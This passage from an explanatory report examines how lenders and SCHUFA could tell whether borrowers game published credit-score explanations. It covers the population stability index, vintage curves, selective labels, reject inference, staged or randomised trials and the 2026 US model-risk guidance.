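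The slow changeover offers a way to separate these causes. Until the end of 2028, SCHUFA could calculate both scores for the same people and check whether the published one loses accuracy faster. A recession would affect both scores. The comparison would still understate gaming somewhat, because actions such as avoiding inquiries also improve the old scores.

There seem to be no published figures yet on whether people have changed their behaviour. SCHUFA could find out without waiting for repayment, because it records inquiries as they happen. It could check whether people now apply for fewer cards or group their applications more closely than they did before March 2026.

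SCHUFA may also have to revise the formula before it has many results. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act bans the use of address data. If the ban covers how long someone has lived at an address, SCHUFA would have to drop a criterion that counts for up to 94 points, and people who had put off moving to protect their score would no longer benefit from having waited. A case about SCHUFA's transparency, which the Federal Court of Justice heard in October 2026, is a less direct threat to the new formula because it concerns the old score.

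## Lenders' records: what they reveal about the loop, and when

Companies that use SCHUFA's new score already know who has applied to them since March 2026, but for most loans they don't yet know who will repay. Every lender that explains its decisions has a similar wait to find out who repays. The table shows what a lender learns about the people who apply in a given month.

| When | What the lender learns | About whom |
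|---|---|---|
| At once | Their files and scores | All applicants |
| After a few months | Who has missed early payments | Borrowers |
| After one to three years | Who has defaulted | Borrowers |
| Never | Who would have repaid | Refused applicants |

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the range of one to three years. While they wait, lenders look for changes in who applies.

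### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index to check a scorecard before they know who has repaid, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The lender sorts applicants into score bands. It then compares each band's current share of applicants, P, with its share when the lender built the scorecard, q. The index adds up the following over all bands, where ln is the natural logarithm:

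PSI = Σ (P − q) ln(P/q).

A rise or a fall in a band's share adds a positive amount. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

| Score band | Share when the lender built the scorecard | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 40% | 0.029 |

The index here is about 0.05, which raises no alarm, although the top band has grown by a third.

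The customary limits don't depend on the number of applicants or bands. Ordinary significance tests are too sensitive, since with 100,000 applicants they reject stability if the share of men moves from 50 to 50.5 percent. Du Pisanie and colleagues instead propose dividing each band's change by √(q(1 − q)) and averaging the results, with the old shares as weights. They treat anything above 0.1 as a practically important change. The bands in the table come to 0.14, so a lender using this measure would investigate.

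A lender can also calculate the index for a single feature. In the earlier card-balance example, the share of applicants with low balances rose from 50 to 70 percent, which gives an index of 0.17. That would justify a closer look, but the figure is the same whether the 400 people gamed the rule or became better borrowers. The index can also rise when no borrower has changed their behavior. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new credit company checks everyone's file for marketing purposes, so every file shows one more inquiry and looks riskier.

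Solozobov tested four monitors of this general kind on 1.37 million loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. Their readings changed when he altered borrowers' features but not when he altered only who repaid, because none of the monitors used repayment data. The loans covered eleven years, and ordinary drift pushed the combined alarm to its maximum in the later periods. A lender that still compared its applicants with a ten-year-old sample might therefore miss any further change after it published an explanation.

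### Vintage curves

Lenders use vintage curves to see changes in repayment. A vintage is all the loans made in the same month or quarter, and its curve shows the share that had defaulted by each later month. Comparing loans of the same age matters because a growing lender always has many young loans that haven't had time to default.

Suppose that the people who were already in the top band default at 3 percent, while the newcomers default at 9 percent. The newcomers make up a quarter of the band, so its default rate rises to

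(30 × 3% + 10 × 9%)/40 = 4.5%.

The next table assumes that the lender makes 1,000 loans a quarter in this band and that defaults build up at a plausible pace.

| Months since the loans were made | Defaults per 1,000 loans before the explanation | Defaults per 1,000 loans after it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| 12 | 12 | 18 |
| 18 | 22 | 33 |
| 24 | 30 | 45 |

After six months, the difference is one or two loans, too few to distinguish from chance. Even after two years, a difference of 15 defaults between one quarter and another could be chance. Comparing four quarters from before the explanation came out with four from after would be enough to rule that out, but the last of those loans would turn two years old three years after the explanation came out.

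The lender should also check separately whether safer borrowers still score higher and whether each score still corresponds to the same risk. At 4.5 percent, the top band is probably still the safest, so the scorecard ranks applicants about as well as before. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that measures of ranking can miss a real change in default rates. The most common alternative, the average squared error of the forecasts, can overstate the change because it also reflects a general rise in defaults.

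A steeper vintage curve shows that borrowers fell behind faster, but not why. In September 2024, the Federal Reserve reported that arrears on American car loans made in 2022 and 2023 had risen appreciably faster than in other vintages, and named higher monthly payments as a possible reason. The CFPB similarly found that, among credit card accounts that fell behind, those opened between 2021 and 2023 did so sooner than those opened in 2019, and it attributed this to riskier customers. The Boston Fed's *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* (2025) found that people who opened accounts in 2021 and 2022 had lower scores than those who did so just before the pandemic, which supports that explanation. It also found that both patterns had reversed by 2024.

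A lender could recognise that case by comparing borrowers with equal scores. If applicants were gaming the system, by contrast, their scores would rise while repayment at each score got worse.

### When American scores rose for another reason

American credit scores rose considerably in 2020 and 2021, which the Federal Reserve (2024) links to pandemic income support and to programmes that let borrowers postpone payments. Lending explanations had little to do with the rise, but it shows what can happen to a lender's data when many borrowers' scores go up at once.

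The credit bureau TransUnion studied people who took out loans in the third quarter of 2021 and whose scores had recently risen. Those with new personal loans or credit cards fell behind about as often as people with scores 25 points lower did before the pandemic. For car loans, the gap was 10 points. Like the newcomers to the top band in the example, these borrowers had scores that had risen further than their ability to repay.

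In another study, TransUnion followed people who had been in hardship programmes and whose scores had improved in 2020. Six months after they opened new cards, 4.8 to 4.9 percent of them were at least 30 days late, compared with 5.1 percent of other customers. A lender that relied on these early results might have concluded that the higher scores were sound. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different people and periods.

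*The Role of Credit Scores*, an essay from the St. Louis Fed, examines the later card debts of people whose score was below 600 three years ago and above 600 one year ago. A lender could use the same simple method to study applicants it once refused and later approved, grouped by the reasons in their refusal letters. No lender or regulator appears to have published such an analysis of people who responded to an explanation.

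### Applicants without results

Such a lender would still lack part of the comparison. In 2012, LendingClub received 390,644 applications and made 53,367 loans, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026). Nearly half of the applications came from people with scores below 660, none of whom got a loan. Suppose LendingClub had told someone with a score of 640 how to reach 660, and she had done so. It would have learned whether she repaid, but without loans to people at 640 for comparison, it couldn't have known whether people like her had become better borrowers or had been good enough all along.

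This is the problem of selective labels, and it can hide borrowers' adaptation. If a lender reads bank statements and turns away everyone who has moved a debt to a relative, its default rates stay the same even if half of its applicants have done so. The problem can also look like adaptation. If the lender stops reading bank statements, it approves riskier people at every score, and defaults rise, as they did when American mortgage lenders screened borrowers less carefully.

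Few lenders know how the applicants they refused would have done. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, is an exception because it once approved 1,967 applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66 percent of those applicants fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39 percent of the customers Monedo had accepted normally. Monedo usually accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants, which implies that 73 to 84 percent of those it normally refused would have fallen that far behind.

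### Reject inference

Most lenders instead have to guess how refused applicants would have repaid, which is called reject inference. They assign these applicants probable results and add them to the data before refitting the model. The simplest method counts them all as bad. Another gives each one the result that the current scorecard predicts. A third, called parcelling, sorts them into score ranges and assumes a default rate for each range, usually higher than the rate among accepted applicants with similar scores.

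The second method can hide gaming. In the card-balance example, 400 people gamed the rule, and the default rate in the low-balance group rose from 5 to 9.3 percent. Suppose the lender could fund only half of that group. It sees a default rate of 9.3 percent among those it accepted and assumes the old 5 percent for the rest. It therefore calculates 7.1 percent for the group, almost exactly the figure for partial improvement.

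Parcelling can produce the opposite mistake. If all 400 had fully improved, the true rate would be 5 percent throughout. But a lender that assumed twice that rate for the people it refused would calculate 7.5 percent overall and might wrongly suspect gaming.

Even without gaming, reject inference helps only modestly. Kozodoi and colleagues tried nine methods on Monedo's data and tested the resulting models on the random approvals. Only four did better overall than ignoring refused applicants, and counting them all as bad did worst. Their own method did best. It adds only the refused applicants whose outcomes a simple model can predict with confidence, and it lowered the share of bad loans among the applicants a lender would accept from 23.9 to 22.1 percent.

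In one study, researchers gained more by changing how they judged a model than by changing how they trained it. Their test includes refused applicants and uses the current scores to guess, many times over, how these people would have repaid. It estimated the model's ability to rank applicants to within about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a test on accepted applicants alone was off by 0.12. If applicants have learned to inflate their scores, the guesses will be too favourable. But in simulations, even when the guesses were poor, the test worked better than one that ignored refused applicants.

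Older data don't fill the gap either. In the lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a method that reused data from earlier versions of the model did no better than retraining on the latest accepted applicants. Another method, which combines predicted results with each applicant's chance of approval, performed badly. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest this happened because a strict cut-off gives people below it no chance of approval.

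### Introducing an explanation in stages

To isolate the effect of an explanation, a lender needs to know what would have happened without it. Comparing results before and after publication isn't enough, because outside changes and borrowers' responses happen at the same time, as in the model by Lee and Zrnic. For example, arrears on American car loans rose faster in the third quarter of 2025 than at any time since early 2024, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). A lender that had published its points table that summer could easily have mistaken this rise for an effect of the table.

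One solution is to publish the explanation in some regions first. Suppose defaults in the top band rise from 3 to 4.5 percent in those regions and from 3 to 3.8 percent elsewhere. The explanation then accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the rise and the economy for 0.8, provided that defaults would otherwise have risen equally in both groups of regions. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a German employment service that tries out a new model either in Bavaria alone or in randomly chosen job centres. Random choice is safer because a recession could affect Bavaria but not the rest of the country.

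The same paper suggests measuring the response rate, the share of people who change their behaviour because of a prediction. Within months, a lender could calculate how many more refused applicants lower their balances in the regions with the explanation than in those without it.

But if a lender sends its points table to only 500 people, nobody will set up a company to exploit it, so the trial may show much less gaming than publication would. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) argues that a trial is safer when people's exposure in it resembles their exposure after a full launch. Giving the table to whole regions comes closer to that, but a newspaper can print it for everyone, and then the other regions no longer serve as a comparison. SCHUFA published its table to the whole country at once, so nobody can now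 run this trial with it.

### Varying the letters

A lender can also vary its letters at random. An American lender can't leave out the principal reasons, so it can't have a group that gets no explanation, but it can vary what it adds to them, such as the threshold, the points for each feature or advice to pay off debt from income. Such a trial would show how the effects of different explanations compare, but not how giving an explanation compares with giving none.

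An experiment comparing versions of the refusal letter would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 3 and 4.5 percent, the lender would need about 2,500 loans for each version. If one in ten refused applicants comes back and gets a loan, the lender would have to send each version to about 25,000 refused applicants.

A more detailed refusal letter may bring back applicants who would otherwise have given up, so those who return after one version of the letter may differ from those who return after another. A fair comparison therefore includes everyone who received each version and counts the loans and defaults that followed per 1,000 refusals.

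Lenders may be able to work out from old records, without a trial, how their predictions affect repayment, for instance when a worse prediction leads to a higher interest rate. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when this is possible. In general it isn't if people with the same file always get the same prediction, because the effect of the prediction then can't be separated from the effect of the file. It is possible if the predictions contain some randomness. It may also be possible if they come in steps, because two people with nearly identical files can then get different interest rates.

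Their model assumes that predictions don't change applicants' features, so it leaves out responses like Marta's. But an American lender that lists only four reasons creates a similar cutoff. It could compare applicants whose card balances were the fourth reason with those whose balances were a close fifth and so weren't listed. If only the first group then paid down its cards, the letter was probably the cause.

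What a lender can learn about the loop depends on the records it keeps. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) treats a record of past predictions as a precondition for estimating their effects. To estimate the effects of explanations, the lender would also need the wording of each letter and the version of the scorecard behind it.

### Comparing people who acted with people who didn't

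The cheapest study takes refused applicants who reapply and compares those who followed the letter's advice with those who didn't. It is also the most misleading, because the people who follow the advice may already have been less likely to default. Suppose the letter advises applicants to pay down their cards, but doing so has no effect on whether they default. Half of those who reapply have steady jobs and default at 8 percent, while the other half default at 20 percent. Three-quarters of the first half pay down their cards, but only a quarter of the second half do. If the lender approves them all, it will see a default rate of 11 percent among those who paid down their cards and 17 percent among those who didn't, so the advice will appear to have cut defaults by about a third among those who followed it.

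Scores also rise without advice. Before the pandemic, 21 percent of Americans in the lowest score band were in a higher one a year later, according to the CFPB. A score that is unusually low because of a bad month will often recover, and the lender may attribute the recovery to its explanation letter.

*Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) offers a way to rank those who know a rule by how willing they are to game it. Its example is health insurers, which can report more diagnoses than their customers have to receive higher payments. The method assumes that everyone has the same to gain and lose from gaming, which is unrealistic for borrowers. It might suit brokers or branches better, since each handles many similar applications and a lender could see which adjust the most.

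### Small random approvals

Random approvals deal most directly with selective labels. A lender that approves a few applicants at random both before and after it publishes an explanation can compare people with the same file at both times, including people it would normally refuse. If it also varies the letters at random, it can separate their effect from that of the economy.

Some lenders already do this for other reasons. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a Nigerian phone lender that approved 4 percent of new applicants regardless of their scores between August 2019 and February 2020. The researchers wanted to know how loans affect people's lives. The first loans were worth at most about $36, which kept the losses small.

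To estimate profits, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 and interest of 17.33 percent. If the lender also recovers only half of what a defaulting borrower owes, then at Monedo's rate of 66 percent bad loans it would lose about $80 on each random approval, or roughly $158,000 on all 1,967. The cost rises quickly with larger loans, so for car loans or mortgages the lender would probably limit random approvals to people just below its threshold. It would also be lending to people it expects to default, and a default can damage their credit records.

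A lender may learn more from a small number of random approvals by combining them with predictions for everyone else. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use a small set of known results and a much larger set of predicted ones to calculate margins of error when predictions change the data. The method was tested in numerical experiments, not on a lender's records.

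### What American supervisors expect in 2026

American bank supervisors don't ask for any of these trials. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the guidance on model risk that most banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes two relevant practices. In outcomes analysis, a bank compares its model's predictions with what happened. In ongoing monitoring, it checks whether the model still works as its products, clients, data and markets change. If the model has got worse, the bank may adjust or rebuild it.

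Both practices would apply to a scorecard, and the guidance extends them to models a bank buys, such as a credit bureau's score. Borrowers learning the rule could count as a change in clients, but the guidance doesn't mention that a bank's own explanations might cause such a change. It also sets no value for the stability index and no deadline for checking results.

The agencies state that the guidance isn't enforceable and that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on model risk and on banks' use of AI.
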